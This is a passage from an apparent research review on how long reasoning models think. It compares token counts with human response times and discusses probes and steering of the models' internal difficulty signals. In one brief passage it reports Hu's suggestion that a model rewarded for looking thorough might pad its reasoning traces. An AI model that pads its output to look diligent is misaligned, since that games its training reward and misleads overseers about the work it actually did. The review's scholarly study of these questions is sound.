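The relationship between length and accuracy also differs between models. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted each model's answers to mathematics problems into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1 was right 93.3 per cent of the time in its third and fourth shortest groups and 44.4 per cent of the time in its longest. QwQ-32B's accuracy fell gradually by about 27 points, and its longest group wasn't the worst. In Qwen3, unusually long traces did not indicate failure. *SELFDOUBT* also describes trace length as inconsistent across models. In Althoubi's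 data, length became less reliable in all eight models on question sets other than the one used for fitting.

### Long traces without an estimate of failure

Longer reasoning is linked to more errors partly because problems with more steps take longer to write out and leave more chances for error. This doesn't explain the whole link, because it also appears among attempts at the same question. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) made this comparison in ten reasoning models and found that shorter traces were more accurate.

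The same study mapped each trace as a set of branches and measured the share of steps in abandoned ones. This share predicted errors better than length did. When the researchers removed failed branches from incorrect traces, accuracy rose substantially, so these branches caused some of the errors as well as making the traces longer. *Know When to Stop* (2026) reports that accuracy fell steadily with length in 960 traces from a small model on competition problems. Among traces of similar length, the wrong ones contained more repeated calculations and more self-contradiction.

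Reasoning length can predict failure even when a solver has no estimate of its chances. Suppose a solver tries up to four approaches in turn, each taking 500 tokens. Each approach has a 50 per cent chance of reaching a dead end, a 40 per cent chance of giving the right answer, and a 10 per cent chance of giving a wrong answer that looks fine. The solver stops at the first answer it gets, or makes a wrong guess after a fourth dead end. Traces of 500, 1,000 or 1,500 tokens will then be right 80 per cent of the time, but traces of 2,000 tokens will be right only 40 per cent of the time, because they include the cases where the solver ran out of approaches.

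This also explains how length could predict errors while failing to follow the scores in the nine-model study. Two quantities can each be related to a third without being related to each other in any fixed way. If a has a correlation of r₁ with correctness and b has a correlation of r₂, the correlation between a and b can lie anywhere in the range

r₁r₂ ± √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)).

Suppose a model's feeling-of-knowing score has a correlation of +0.4 with correctness, and its reasoning length has a correlation of −0.4 with correctness. The correlation between score and length could then be anywhere from −1 to +0.68. A model could therefore write less when its score is high, as the Claude models did, or write more, as the open-weight models did, even though high scores and short traces both tended to go with right answers in both groups.

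## Token counts compared with human response times

Models differ widely in how many tokens they use for the same work, so a raw token count is a poor guide to how demanding a problem was. Researchers have therefore asked whether the problems on which a model writes the most are also the ones that take people longest. A match would mean that the same problems take both more work, but it wouldn't show what makes either stop, which depends on what happens within an attempt.

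### Seven tasks and two kinds of correlation

*The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, November 2025) compared the length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning with the time people took on the same problems. The study used seven tasks, which its first author listed in a series of posts (de Varda, 2025): arithmetic in digits and in words, two kinds of logic problem, relational reasoning, intuitive reasoning, and ARC. Each ARC puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids that illustrate a transformation, which the solver must work out and apply to a new grid. The researchers counted tokens instead of timing the model because the model's running time depends more on the computer than on the problem, as MIT News explains in *The cost of thinking*.

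The within-task correlation measures how closely token counts and average human response times rise and fall together across problems of the same kind, such as syllogisms. *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty* (Davidson, 2026) reports correlations for seven tasks, which range from 0.34 to 0.89 and average 0.57. At a correlation of 0.57, token counts account for about a third of the variation in human times, since 0.57² is 0.32.

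For the cross-task correlation, the researchers averaged the human times and token counts for each task, which left seven pairs of numbers with a correlation of 0.97. This is much higher than 0.57, but one extreme task can produce such a figure almost by itself. Suppose six tasks take people an average of 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 seconds, and a model uses 900, 600, 500, 1,000, 800 and 700 tokens on them. The correlation is 0.03. Adding a seventh task that takes people 60 seconds and the model 6,000 tokens raises it to 0.99.

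The real tasks may be less lopsided than that. But ARC was the most demanding task for both people and models, and arithmetic the least, so these two probably contribute a lot to the correlation. Even without an outlier, a correlation based on seven points is imprecise. The standard formula gives a 95 per cent interval from about 0.80 to almost 1, and it assumes that the tasks are a random sample, which they weren't.

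Tasks also differ in ways that have little to do with reasoning. People can read and answer a sum in a moment, but to solve an ARC puzzle they have to study several grids and then build the answer by editing another one. De Varda also reports a correlation of 0.92 across all individual problems in the seven tasks. This figure combines the comparisons within and between tasks, so the large differences between tasks can keep it high even where the match within a task is modest.

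According to MIT News, the researchers see the match as one way reasoning models think like humans, but not as a sign that the models recreate human intelligence. All three accounts of reasoning length could explain the match, as they could other comparisons between easy and hard problems.

### Three letters and three replies

The journal published three critical letters in 2026, and de Varda and colleagues replied to each of them.

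Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, tested whether changing the length of the reasoning trace affects accuracy. They ran the larger GPT-OSS model on six of the tasks at low, medium and high effort settings, and with no reasoning trace. Accuracy barely changed in five of the six. They argued that if the tokens stood for the kind of work that takes people time, accuracy should have risen with more tokens and fallen with fewer.

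They also looked at 12 sums with one-digit or two-digit numbers. People took longer over the two-digit sums, but the model used about as many tokens on both. The set is small, and a model that represents a two-digit number as a single token may not need more computation for it than for a one-digit number.

The effort experiment is good evidence that the model didn't need much of what it wrote. Part of the explanation may be that accuracy can't rise on problems a model already solves. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) had to leave arithmetic out of a later analysis because every reasoning model was at ceiling. But a ceiling can't explain why removing the trace did so little harm. The experiment doesn't contradict the original correlation, though. If a higher effort setting doubled the length of every trace, the longest traces would still be on the same problems. *Effort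 as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that the match with human response times stayed much the same across effort settings in two GPT-OSS models.

Vankov and colleagues suggest that the correlation comes from training data in which harder problems have longer worked solutions. The model would then be reproducing a pattern, as the learned-mapping account holds. Davidson objects that developers also train many reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, by rewarding correct answers, so imitation can't be the only influence on length. That is true, but the mapping could still be learned, because a model can also learn from those rewards that certain kinds of question call for long traces.

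De Varda and colleagues replied that reasoning traces are linked to accuracy and reflect the main dimensions of a problem's complexity. The task-steps account predicts a link with complexity, so they defended the correlation without showing that the models regulate their effort.

In a letter, Yueqing Hu questioned whether token counts measure the effort of thinking. Hu argued that a reasoning trace may be "performative scaffolding", text that need not record the computation behind the answer. Wang notes that Hu also discusses the possibility that training rewards features of the trace as well as the final answer. A model rewarded for looking thorough might write at length whether or not the extra text helped.

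Probe experiments by Boppana and colleagues give Hu some support, since the model's final choice on easy questions could often be predicted from the start of the trace. De Varda also said in MIT News that traces often contain errors or nonsense even when the answer is right, and that the real computation probably isn't in language. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* calls the token count a coarse measure of computational cost and suggests that the number of layers each token needs might be a better one.

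The reply to Hu was that traces don't have to be faithful to account for the effort of human thinking. This is right about correlations. If 60 per cent of every trace were padding, removing it would shorten all the traces in proportion and leave the correlation unchanged. But the amount of padding might depend on the question. A model that padded its traces more when a question looked hard could match human response times without needing the extra text.

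In a letter, Marin Dujmović made the more general objection that similar behaviour doesn't show a similar mechanism. A child and a calculator both take longer over longer sums. Vankov and colleagues give a more striking example from Centaur, a language model whose developers saw it as a guide for theories of human cognition. In a digit memory test, Centaur could repeat 256 digits perfectly, which hardly any person could do.

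De Varda and colleagues replied that the match is an empirical phenomenon worth explaining. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, similarly treats it as a possible sign that people and models face similar constraints, without making a claim about mechanism. Dujmović could agree with that, but it is a weaker claim than saying the models think like humans, because systems with nothing else in common can take longer on the same problems.

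### Everyday stories with length held constant

Long problems take longer to read, and may also give a model more to write about. Arthur therefore removed the effect of problem length in a new experiment on abduction, which means choosing the best explanation for something. Each item gave the beginning and end of a short story and two possible explanations of what happened in between. In one, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and at the end the performers "had to make it seem like part of the act". Either Alec jumped up in front of everyone, or his phone rang during a performance. (The phone is the intended answer.)

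There were 160 items, and 120 people answered 40 each. Human time had a correlation of 0.67 with item length, so a simple comparison with token counts could have been badly misleading. Arthur used a partial correlation, which measures how two quantities are related once a third has been allowed for:

r(tokens, time | length) = (r_tt − r_tl × r_hl) / √((1 − r_tl²)(1 − r_hl²)),

where r_tt is the correlation between tokens and human time, r_tl is the one between tokens and length, and r_hl is the one between human time and length. If tokens had a correlation of 0.5 with both human time and length, the partial correlation would be only about 0.26.

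| Model | Partial correlation with human time |
|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.55 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.33 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.30 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (no reasoning training) | 0.20 |

Reading time alone therefore doesn't explain the match. Human times are noisy, and Arthur estimates that GPT-OSS-120B's token counts account for 35 per cent of the variation that any measure could explain. Every reasoning model's token counts correlated more closely with human times than those of DeepSeek-V3, R1's counterpart without reasoning training. Arthur takes this as evidence that reasoning traces capture something ordinary text generation doesn't. But the difference between V3 and R1, the most direct comparison, was too small to rule out chance.

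These figures come from a single run of each model, and the length of a trace varies partly by chance. When Arthur averaged 25 runs of GPT-OSS-20B at its recommended settings, the correlation between its token counts and human response times rose from 0.41 to 0.55. For Qwen3-32B, it rose from 0.23 to 0.32. The original study may therefore have underestimated the correlation within tasks.

Arthur chose abduction because the items have no formal features that indicate how hard they are. A model could learn that syllogisms containing "some are not" are usually difficult, but nothing comparable marks a difficult story. This makes a crude learned mapping less likely, but it doesn't show that the models were estimating their chances. When both explanations are plausible, there is more to weigh on each side, and both people and models may take longer for the same reason that unclear dots slow down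 a viewer.

People and models also tended to fail on the same items. People were right 82.5 per cent of the time on items R1 got right and 47.8 per cent on items it got wrong. Higher effort settings improved accuracy on the hardest third of the items, which suggests that Vankov and colleagues might not have found flat results on harder problems.

### Made-up words and offensive posts

The match disappears in some tasks. *Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026) used made-up words that follow Italian spelling patterns but have no meaning. In one experiment, 60 Italian speakers saw a real word and chose which of two made-up words seemed closer to it in meaning, for example whether *enfi* or *mavinchi* was closer to *alcolismo* (alcoholism). In another, 60 other Italian speakers saw a made-up word and chose between two real ones. Each experiment had 50 items.

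Chen and colleagues measured human difficulty by response time and by how evenly people split between the options. Neither measure was consistently related to the number of reasoning tokens that DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini used, although o4-mini showed some positive links.

The models may simply have missed what makes an item hard for people. In the first experiment, neither model matched people's choices reliably more often than chance. Their answers were also unstable. Across three runs of each version of the task, o4-mini gave the same answer every time on between 16 and 32 per cent of the items, compared with the 25 per cent expected from coin tosses. If a model gets little information from the sound of *mavinchi*, there is no reason to expect it to find the same items hard as people do. The match between reasoning length and human response times may therefore depend on whether people and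 models use the same information.

Davidson used a task in which people and models do share an obvious cue. The task was to choose which of two synthetic social media posts was more likely to break a hate speech policy. The posts varied in topic, author, replies, number of likes, and the type of slur, if any. The choice is easy when only one post contains a serious slur, but when both contain the same slur, it depends on the other details.

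The 1,854 people in the experiment took 31 per cent longer when the slurs were the same. All six reasoning models also produced more tokens, from 51 per cent more for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 306 per cent more for Qwen 3.5 9B. Davidson set the difficulty in advance by choosing the posts, so human response times weren't used to decide which items were hard.

The correlation was between 0.15 and 0.19 for individual decisions, but rose to between 0.85 and 0.93 when Davidson grouped the pairs of posts by the kinds of language they contained and averaged within each group. Seven kinds of language give 28 possible combinations, so each average covers nearly a thousand decisions, and most of the differences between individual people and posts cancel out. The same combinations therefore tend to be harder for both people and models, but the length of a single trace is only weakly related to how long a particular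 person would take over the same choice.

Summaries of Gemini's reasoning help explain the longer traces. Gemini mentioned secondary details, such as replies and likes, more often when both posts had the same slur. It had more to compare, which fits the task-steps account. Davidson acknowledges that the models may also have learned to write more about ambiguous comparisons in general. The task has no correct answers, so it can't show whether the extra reasoning was useful.

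### Success and failure on the same problem

These studies all test whether people and models take longer over the same problems. Wang calls this difficulty registration and distinguishes it from deliberation allocation, which is how a person or model distributes further work after running into difficulty. Two students might both spend longest on the same exam question, but one keeps going until she solves it while the other repeats the same steps until he gives up.

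To look for such differences, Wang reanalysed three of the tasks in the data that de Varda and colleagues released, comparing successful and failed attempts. The data for these tasks included 4,091 human attempts at 400 visual puzzles from ARC, 1,536 at 144 intuitive reasoning problems, and 20,052 at 86 relational problems. Wang compared these with attempts by six reasoning models whose traces are public, including DeepSeek-R1 and both GPT-OSS models.

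On the visual puzzles, the usual match between reasoning length and human time was modest. The rank correlation was between 0.16 and 0.30 for the five reasoning models with enough data, and −0.05 for DeepSeek-V3.

Comparing the average times of successful and failed attempts can be misleading, because people spend longer on hard puzzles and fail them more often. Suppose people make 100 attempts at an easy puzzle, of which 80 succeed after 40 seconds and 20 fail after 30. They also make 100 attempts at a hard puzzle, of which 40 succeed after 80 seconds and 60 fail after 60. Successes take a third longer than failures on each puzzle, but over all 200 attempts, successes average about 53 seconds and failures 52.5. Wang found much the same in the human data, where the overall gap was close to zero.

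Wang therefore held the puzzle fixed with a regression:

log t = α + βc + β_M(c × M) + agent + item + error.

Here t is the time or number of tokens, c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and M is 1 for a model and 0 for a person. The agent term accounts for the typical length of each model's attempts, and of people's as a group, and the item term does the same for each puzzle. The slope β is how much longer, in log units, people's successful attempts last than their failed ones on the same puzzle, and β_M is how much the models' slope differs from people's.

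On the visual puzzles, β_M was −0.66, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.81 to −0.50. Since e^−0.66 is about 0.52, the ratio of successful to failed length was about half as large for models as for people. People spent longer on attempts that succeeded, while models produced longer traces when they failed. Four other versions of the analysis gave estimates between −0.66 and −0.94.

The table shows the slopes when Wang fitted people and models separately, and the difference when they shared a single regression.

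| Task | People | Models | Difference in the shared regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | +0.24 | −0.23 | −0.66 |
| Intuitive reasoning | +0.10 | −0.33 | −0.41 |
| Relational reasoning | +0.42 | +0.31 | −0.97 |

A slope of +0.24 means successful attempts lasted about 27 per cent longer than failed ones, and a slope of −0.23 means successful traces were about 21 per cent shorter. The intuitive reasoning problems show the same pattern as the visual puzzles, although the human slope for the intuitive problems could be due to chance.

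On the relational problems, successful attempts were longer for both people and models in separate regressions, but in the shared regression the models' slope changed from +0.31 to −0.50. The separate regression for models uses only their own traces to estimate how long each problem should take. The shared one is based mostly on people's attempts, which were far more numerous. If a problem is easy for people but hard for models, the shared regression predicts a short trace, so the models' long traces look excessive. Because the models also tend to fail on such problems, failure appears to go with excess length. Each model also made only five to eight errors on the relational problems, so a few unusual ones could have a large effect.

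The same problem may affect the visual puzzles to some extent, since the gap between the separate slopes is 0.47, smaller than the shared estimate of 0.66. But the models' slope on these puzzles is negative even when estimated without the human data.

### Different solvers, one attempt each

The released data contain only one trace from each model for each problem, so nobody can compare a model's successful and failed attempts at the same puzzle. The models' slope instead compares different models on the same puzzle. If GPT-OSS solves a puzzle with a trace that is unusually short for GPT-OSS, and QwQ-32B fails on it with a trace that is unusually long for QwQ-32B, the pair contributes to a negative slope.

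A puzzle can be harder for one model than for another. QwQ may have written more because its method needed more steps, and failed because those steps gave it more chances to make a mistake. That would produce long failures even if neither model ever persisted too long. Successes were also scarce, with QwQ solving 20 of the 400 visual puzzles and R1 solving 61 of the 298 for which it gave an answer Wang could score.

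*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* provides better evidence on single models. Among attempts at the same question, shorter traces were again more accurate. The study used different questions and had no human comparison, but it makes it more likely that the pattern Wang found also occurs within a single model.

The human slope has a similar weakness, because the data don't record who made each attempt. Conscientious people may take longer and solve more puzzles, while others click through and fail quickly. Successful attempts would then last longer even if no individual adjusted their time to the puzzle.

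Wang used records of people's edits to their answer grids to look for signs of engagement. Among failed attempts, the quickest quarter had a median of 16 edits and the slowest quarter 79, which suggests that some people gave up early and others worked hard without finding the answer. When Wang adjusted for the number of edits, the human slope fell from 0.24 to 0.13, so about half of the extra time on successful attempts was associated with more editing. Some of that editing may just be entering the answer, since only failed attempts can leave the grid unfinished. Success was also linked to more extra time on the hardest puzzles (a slope of 0.32) than on the easiest quarter (0.13).

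The models' failed traces also differed from their successful ones in content. On the visual puzzles, failed traces contained 0.43 more words of hesitation, such as "wait" and "hmm", per 1,000 characters. On the relational problems, they contained more repetition. Wang controlled for length in both comparisons, which matters because in the model Althoubi examined, words of doubt stopped predicting errors once length was accounted for.

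Training a model to reason may not be why its wrong answers are longer. DeepSeek-V3, which has no separate reasoning trace, also wrote much longer answers to the relational problems when it was wrong.

### Persisting and knowing when to stop

Wang explains the difference between people and models in terms of the value of computation. People may give up when they no longer expect progress, while a model may still rate the next step as promising. The expected progress might also be the same for both but valued differently, because continuing takes a person time and effort, while a model's training may have penalized extra text little or not at all.

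Whether an attempt succeeded is a poor guide to what the solver expected, however. Suppose each 1,000 tokens has a 20 per cent chance of producing the answer, and a solver sensibly decides to stop after 5,000. Its successes will average about 2,600 tokens, and every failure will take the full 5,000. Long failures can therefore result from a good policy. Giving up quickly isn't necessarily wise, because some of the people who did so might have solved the puzzle in another minute.

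This makes it hard to say whether either group stopped when more thought was unlikely to help, which is one of the four signs of effort regulation. The brief human failures are consistent with stopping for that reason, but Ackerman's participants spent slightly longer on the answers they withheld than on those they submitted, so people don't always give up quickly on hopeless problems. A correlation across problems doesn't help, because it shows that length tends to rise with difficulty, whereas a good regulator's effort should eventually fall as problems get harder.

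These comparisons also did not test whether length depends on the solver's own estimate of success. When the problems differ, their difficulty changes along with any estimate. Wang kept the problem the same, but compared different solvers and used the result of each attempt in place of an estimate. To test whether the standard for an acceptable answer falls with time, researchers would need to measure confidence during the work. A higher rate of "hmm" in failed traces is at best an indirect measure of confidence.

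The studies didn't vary the stakes or impose deadlines on people and models together, so they also can't show whether the two adjust to such changes in similar ways. Arthur asked both to answer correctly and as quickly as they could, but didn't test how either would respond to a different instruction.

Wang proposes an experiment that would at least measure what persistence is worth. Researchers would run the same model on the same problem many times, assign each run a token budget at random, and ask for an answer when the reasoning ended or the budget ran out. The quantity of interest is

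P(correct | budget set to b, model, problem).

If this probability rises with the budget, long traces help on average, even though some end in failure. If it levels off while the traces keep growing, the model is continuing past the point where more reasoning helps.

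## A mapping learned in training, or regulation during reasoning

A model could learn in training a good reasoning length for each kind of problem. It would then use a sensible number of tokens without estimating anything. Wang's proposed experiment couldn't detect this, because it measures whether longer reasoning is worthwhile, not what the length depends on.

### What counts as a mapping

Reasoning models normally pick each token partly at random, but software can make them deterministic by always taking the most likely token. A model that gets the same prompt twice then writes the same trace twice, so its reasoning length is a function of the prompt:

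L = f(x),

where x is the prompt and L is the length. This is true of any model, including one that monitors its work with great care. It would be true of the girl who doubted her sum, if someone could put her back at her desk in exactly the same state. So the fact that the prompt determines the length can't decide between the accounts.

They differ about the route from prompt to length. Let c be the model's estimate of its chance of success, which depends on the prompt and on the work so far. On the self-estimate account, length depends on this estimate:

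L = g(x, c).

On the learned-mapping account, features of the prompt determine the length without going through c. The model may still have an estimate and report it when asked, but changing the estimate would not change the length.

The decisive test is therefore to change c and keep x the same. Suppose a model writes 6,000 tokens on an integral that it estimates it has a 30 per cent chance of solving. An experimenter then raises that estimate to 90 per cent inside the running model. The trace should shrink if the estimate sets its length, but stay at about 6,000 tokens if the appearance of the integral does.

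The experimenter also has to show that the altered state is an estimate. Even a pure mapping works through some internal state, and altering that state will change the reasoning length even if the state doesn't estimate anything.

### Mazes and empty grids

Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, studied a model whose training they controlled completely. They used A*, a standard procedure that finds a shortest path through a maze. A* keeps a list of cells it has reached and next explores the one with the lowest sum of distance from the start and estimated distance to the goal. The number of operations it needs exactly measures problem complexity.

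The researchers generated 500,000 mazes on a 30 × 30 grid with one algorithm and recorded every step A* took on each. They then trained a transformer from scratch to write out the steps, followed by the path. On 1,000 new mazes from the same algorithm, the model found a correct path 80 per cent of the time, and the lengths of its traces roughly followed those of A*. On mazes from other algorithms, the lengths were only loosely related, and on one unfamiliar kind of maze they were unrelated.

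The model did worst on 100 grids with no walls. It solved five of them, and on some it wrote until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens. An empty grid is trivial for a person, but A* may still explore many equally good routes before it reaches the goal. That doesn't explain the model's long traces, though, because Palod and colleagues found very little correlation between the length of its traces and the length of A*'s traces on the same grids.

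They conclude that trace length reflects how closely a problem resembles the training data, and that the match on familiar mazes comes from approximate recall. The learned-mapping account predicts this for unfamiliar problems, but the task-steps account can also explain the results. The model may have followed the procedure step by step on familiar mazes and failed to follow it correctly on the others. It failed on 95 of 100 empty grids, so the trace lengths there mostly show how long the model continues after the procedure has gone wrong.

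The model also learned purely by imitation. Its training didn't reward right answers, so it didn't encourage the model to check its work when uncertain or stop when confident, except where copying A* required it. Training by reinforcement can encourage such habits. The maze study shows that trace length can follow complexity without any estimate of success, but not that reasoning models work this way.

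Subbarao Kambhampati, who co-wrote the paper, does think something similar happens in reasoning models. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), he suggests that they perform "approximate retrieval" from their training data, and compares their traces to the mumbling people do to jog their memory. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismisses the critical papers of 2025. He attributes Apple's puzzle results to a quirk of training that he says is absent from OpenAI's models from GPT-5.5 onwards. Bubeck has an obvious interest in defending those models, and outsiders can't inspect them. In any case, the retrieval hypothesis doesn't settle what makes a model stop reasoning, since even a person mumbling to recall a name may stop either because it comes to her or because she decides that it won't.

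### Students that copied a teacher

Many smaller reasoning models also learn by imitation. In distillation, developers generate traces with a large teacher model and train a smaller student model to reproduce them. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, tested whether students also learn which problems need long traces. They compared human response times with the token counts of DeepSeek-R1, six of its students and ordinary instruction-following versions of the same six models. They used the same tasks as de Varda and colleagues, except the visual puzzles.

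| Models | Average correlation with human times |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-V3, a standard chat model | 0.56 |
| Ordinary versions of the six smaller models | 0.53 |
| The six students | 0.34 |

The students wrote about as much as their teacher overall and solved more problems than the ordinary versions did, but their extra length went to different problems than the teacher's. Across problems, their token counts correlated with the teacher's at only 0.32, compared with 0.39 for the ordinary versions.

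Hu and colleagues explain this with what they call a linear inflation law, according to which students multiply their usual length by about 2.44 however complex the problem is. Their own results rule out a constant factor for every trace. They correlated the logarithm of the token count with the logarithm of human time, and

log(2.44 × L) = log 2.44 + log L.

Adding the same amount to every value doesn't change a correlation. If the students had lengthened every trace by the same factor, the correlation with human times would have stayed at 0.53, but it fell to 0.34. The 2.44 is the slope of a line fitted to each model's average tokens divided by its accuracy, so it describes averages rather than single traces.

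The study also attributes human-like allocation to reinforcement learning, but this is only partly convincing. The ordinary versions of the smaller models aren't reasoning models, yet they reached 0.53, not far below R1. The teacher is also far larger than its students, which could explain some of the gap. The safer conclusion is that a model can learn the typical length of a teacher's traces without learning which problems need longer ones. This crude mapping also matters for the experiments on internal signals described below, because most of them used these same students.

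### The same pattern at every effort setting

If training fixes how a model divides its tokens among problems, changing the effort setting afterwards should barely affect that division. Yueqing Hu and Tianhong Wang tested this in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, using deterministic decoding and the same six tasks. The average correlation between token counts and human times was about 0.52 at all three settings (low, medium and high). They infer that training fixes the model's policy, and that reasoning models apply a "compiled" sense of difficulty rather than working it out as they go.

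The test was weaker than it looks, because the effort settings hardly changed how much the models wrote. On both arithmetic tasks, the models used about as many tokens at high effort as at low. The changes were larger on tasks with longer traces, but still small compared with the differences in length between tasks.

The statistics are also inconclusive, as Hu and Wang acknowledge. Their Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are if the setting matters and if it doesn't, were between 0.41 and 0.43. The data are therefore about 2.4 times as probable if the setting has no effect, but by convention even moderate evidence requires a ratio of three. Each comparison had only 12 pairs of correlations, from two models on six tasks.

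Even a firmer result would not have distinguished between the two accounts. A model could use a higher certainty threshold at a higher effort setting, much as a student might raise her norm of study, and still write most where its estimates were lowest.

The study's arithmetic results are more informative. Hu and Wang compared easier and harder sums, such as adding two numbers or three, or adding with and without a carry. The models used more tokens on the harder sums in 47 of 48 comparisons. The larger model reliably wrote more for sums with a carry when they were in digits but not when they were in words, and human response times show the same difference. A mapping as coarse as "arithmetic takes 100 tokens" couldn't produce these results. However, a third number adds a step, so the number of steps in the task explains most of the pattern without the model having to estimate difficulty.

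### Lengths that are predictable in advance

A mapping from prompts to lengths should leave traces inside the model before it starts to reason. Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, looked for these traces in QwQ-32B and several models distilled from R1. They gave each model competition mathematics problems and recorded its activations at the marker that opens the reasoning section, before it had written anything. A linear formula fitted to these activations predicted the number of reasoning tokens on new problems. The correlation between predicted and actual length was over 0.8 across a range of model sizes. In one model it was 0.84, which means the formula accounted for roughly 70 per cent of the variation in length.

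Sheng and colleagues conclude that the models plan their reasoning length in advance. *Fuel Gauge* (2026) proposes much the same for models that handle images as well as text, on the grounds that their traces get longer as their accuracy falls. But length can be predictable without being planned. A hard problem might cause trouble during the reasoning, and that trouble might prolong the trace. The 70 per cent therefore doesn't separate lengths fixed at the start from lengths that depend on predictable difficulties along the way.

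Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained probes on the activations of 60 models to predict problem difficulty. The best probes reached a rank correlation of 0.88 for contest mathematics and 0.81 for programming, where the difficulty ratings came from human performance, but only 0.58 for school mathematics, where the ratings came from the success rates of other language models. The researchers infer that models represent difficulty for people better than difficulty for models. However, the school problems also differ in content, which may explain part of the gap. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a difficulty probe still worked after controlling for the length and topic of the prompt.

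None of those labels measures the model's own chance of success. *Predictive Scheduling for Efficient Inference-Time Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer. It used small networks to predict, from the hidden states of one model distilled from R1, how likely that model was to answer correctly at different reasoning budgets. The middle layers gave the best predictions, though the correlation was moderate. A system needs its chances of success at several budgets to calculate the value of computation. Some of that information seems to be available in the hidden states, but this doesn't show whether the model uses it.

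There is some evidence that reasoning training changes how models work and not only how much they write. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, followed the hidden states of six reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts. They measured how directly each model's state travelled from the start of its reasoning to the end:

directness = straight-line distance / length of the path.

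Longer traces have less direct paths almost automatically, so the researchers removed the effect of length. After this correction, the reasoning models took more direct paths on harder programming problems, with a median correlation of +0.41, while the ordinary models showed almost no relationship. The contrast was weaker in mathematics and nearly absent in logic. In programming, at least, the reasoning models seem to respond to difficulty by changing how they reason, not only by reasoning longer. But probes on the prompt didn't detect difficulty any more easily in the reasoning models than in the ordinary ones, so the change apparently doesn't come from a clearer representation of difficulty before reasoning begins.

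If the length were fixed at the start, the trace would also continue after the model found the answer, and it often does. Tu and colleagues had a language model mark the step where each right answer first appeared. The median position was about a third of the way through the trace in QwQ-32B and 43 per cent of the way through in a small Qwen3 model. However, the position varied a lot from problem to problem, and a model that continued in order to check its answer would produce the same figures.

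### Changing a signal while the prompt stays the same

Researchers can alter a model's internal state with a technique called steering. They find a direction in the activations that is associated with some property, then add or subtract it while the model runs. The prompt doesn't change, so steering has the form of the decisive test.

Sheng and colleagues subtracted the average activations on the easiest mathematics problems in their set from the average on the hardest. They did the same for the levels in between, and the resulting directions were almost identical. Adding the shared direction to a model's activations made the model reason for longer, while subtracting it shortened the reasoning and usually led to fewer correct answers. The direction worked at least partly by changing the probability of the end-of-thinking marker, which fell when they added the direction and rose when they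 subtracted it. The length of the final answer stayed the same.

This is good evidence that an internal signal affects length. But the direction came from the dataset's difficulty levels, so it may represent how hard a problem looks rather than how likely the model is to get it wrong. A mapping from hard-looking prompts to long traces would need a signal of how hard the problem looks. To separate the two readings, one could build the direction from problems at a single difficulty level, comparing those the model usually solves with those it usually fails.

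In *Overclocking LLM Reasoning*, Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf (2025) looked for a signal that changes as a model reasons. They labelled every token in a trace by its relative position, so that the 250th token of 1,000 got 0.25, and fitted a linear probe to predict this position from the last layer's activations. The predictions followed the true position well, although *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that similar probes did much worse on long traces.

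Eisenstadt and colleagues then pushed the model's activations towards "nearly finished". One problem asked how many ways eight people can sit at a round table if three of them want to sit together. The unaltered model had still not settled on an answer after 2,048 tokens, while the altered one reached the right answer, 720, in 806. They suggest that tracking progress may enable some aspects of self-regulation and metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking.

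Their intervention can't establish this because they made the change in the last layer, close to where the model turns its state into probabilities for the next token. Adding a direction there may make concluding words more likely and "wait" less likely without changing any judgement about the work. Progress is also different from success, since a student can be on the last page of an exam and know that most of her answers are wrong.

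Other steering studies raise the same difficulty. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) identified a region of states that models enter just before they answer. Pushing the activations towards this region shortened the reasoning, and pushing them away prolonged it. *ThinkEdit* (2025) also extracted directions that control reasoning length. These directions could control how long a model reasons without representing the model's judgement of how much reasoning is needed.

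When Lugoloobi and Russell steered a small mathematics model towards "easy", it wrote less and solved more problems. This was partly because the steering prevented a fault in the unaltered model, which sometimes repeated a single word until it ran out of space. That part of the effect is not evidence that the model regulates how much it reasons.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used a probe to predict from a model's states whether its answer would be right, then tried seven ways of steering the model with that signal. The outputs changed, but not in the intended direction. The tests were small, and the author notes that a probe can pick up anything that correlates with right answers. A signal that predicts success well may not affect what the model does next, so the failure doesn't show that the model lacks an estimate of whether its answer will be right.

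A convincing experiment would use many runs on one problem, so that the prompt couldn't explain any difference. The experimenter would look for a direction in the model's activations that separates, partway through, the runs that will succeed from those that will fail. She would then shift new runs along that direction and compare the effect with that of random shifts of the same size. If the direction encodes an estimate of the chance of success, the shift should change the model's stated confidence and how often it says "I don't know", as well as the length of its reasoning. Only the length would change if the direction just made the end marker come sooner.

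### Habits that keep the doubt, and habits that drop it

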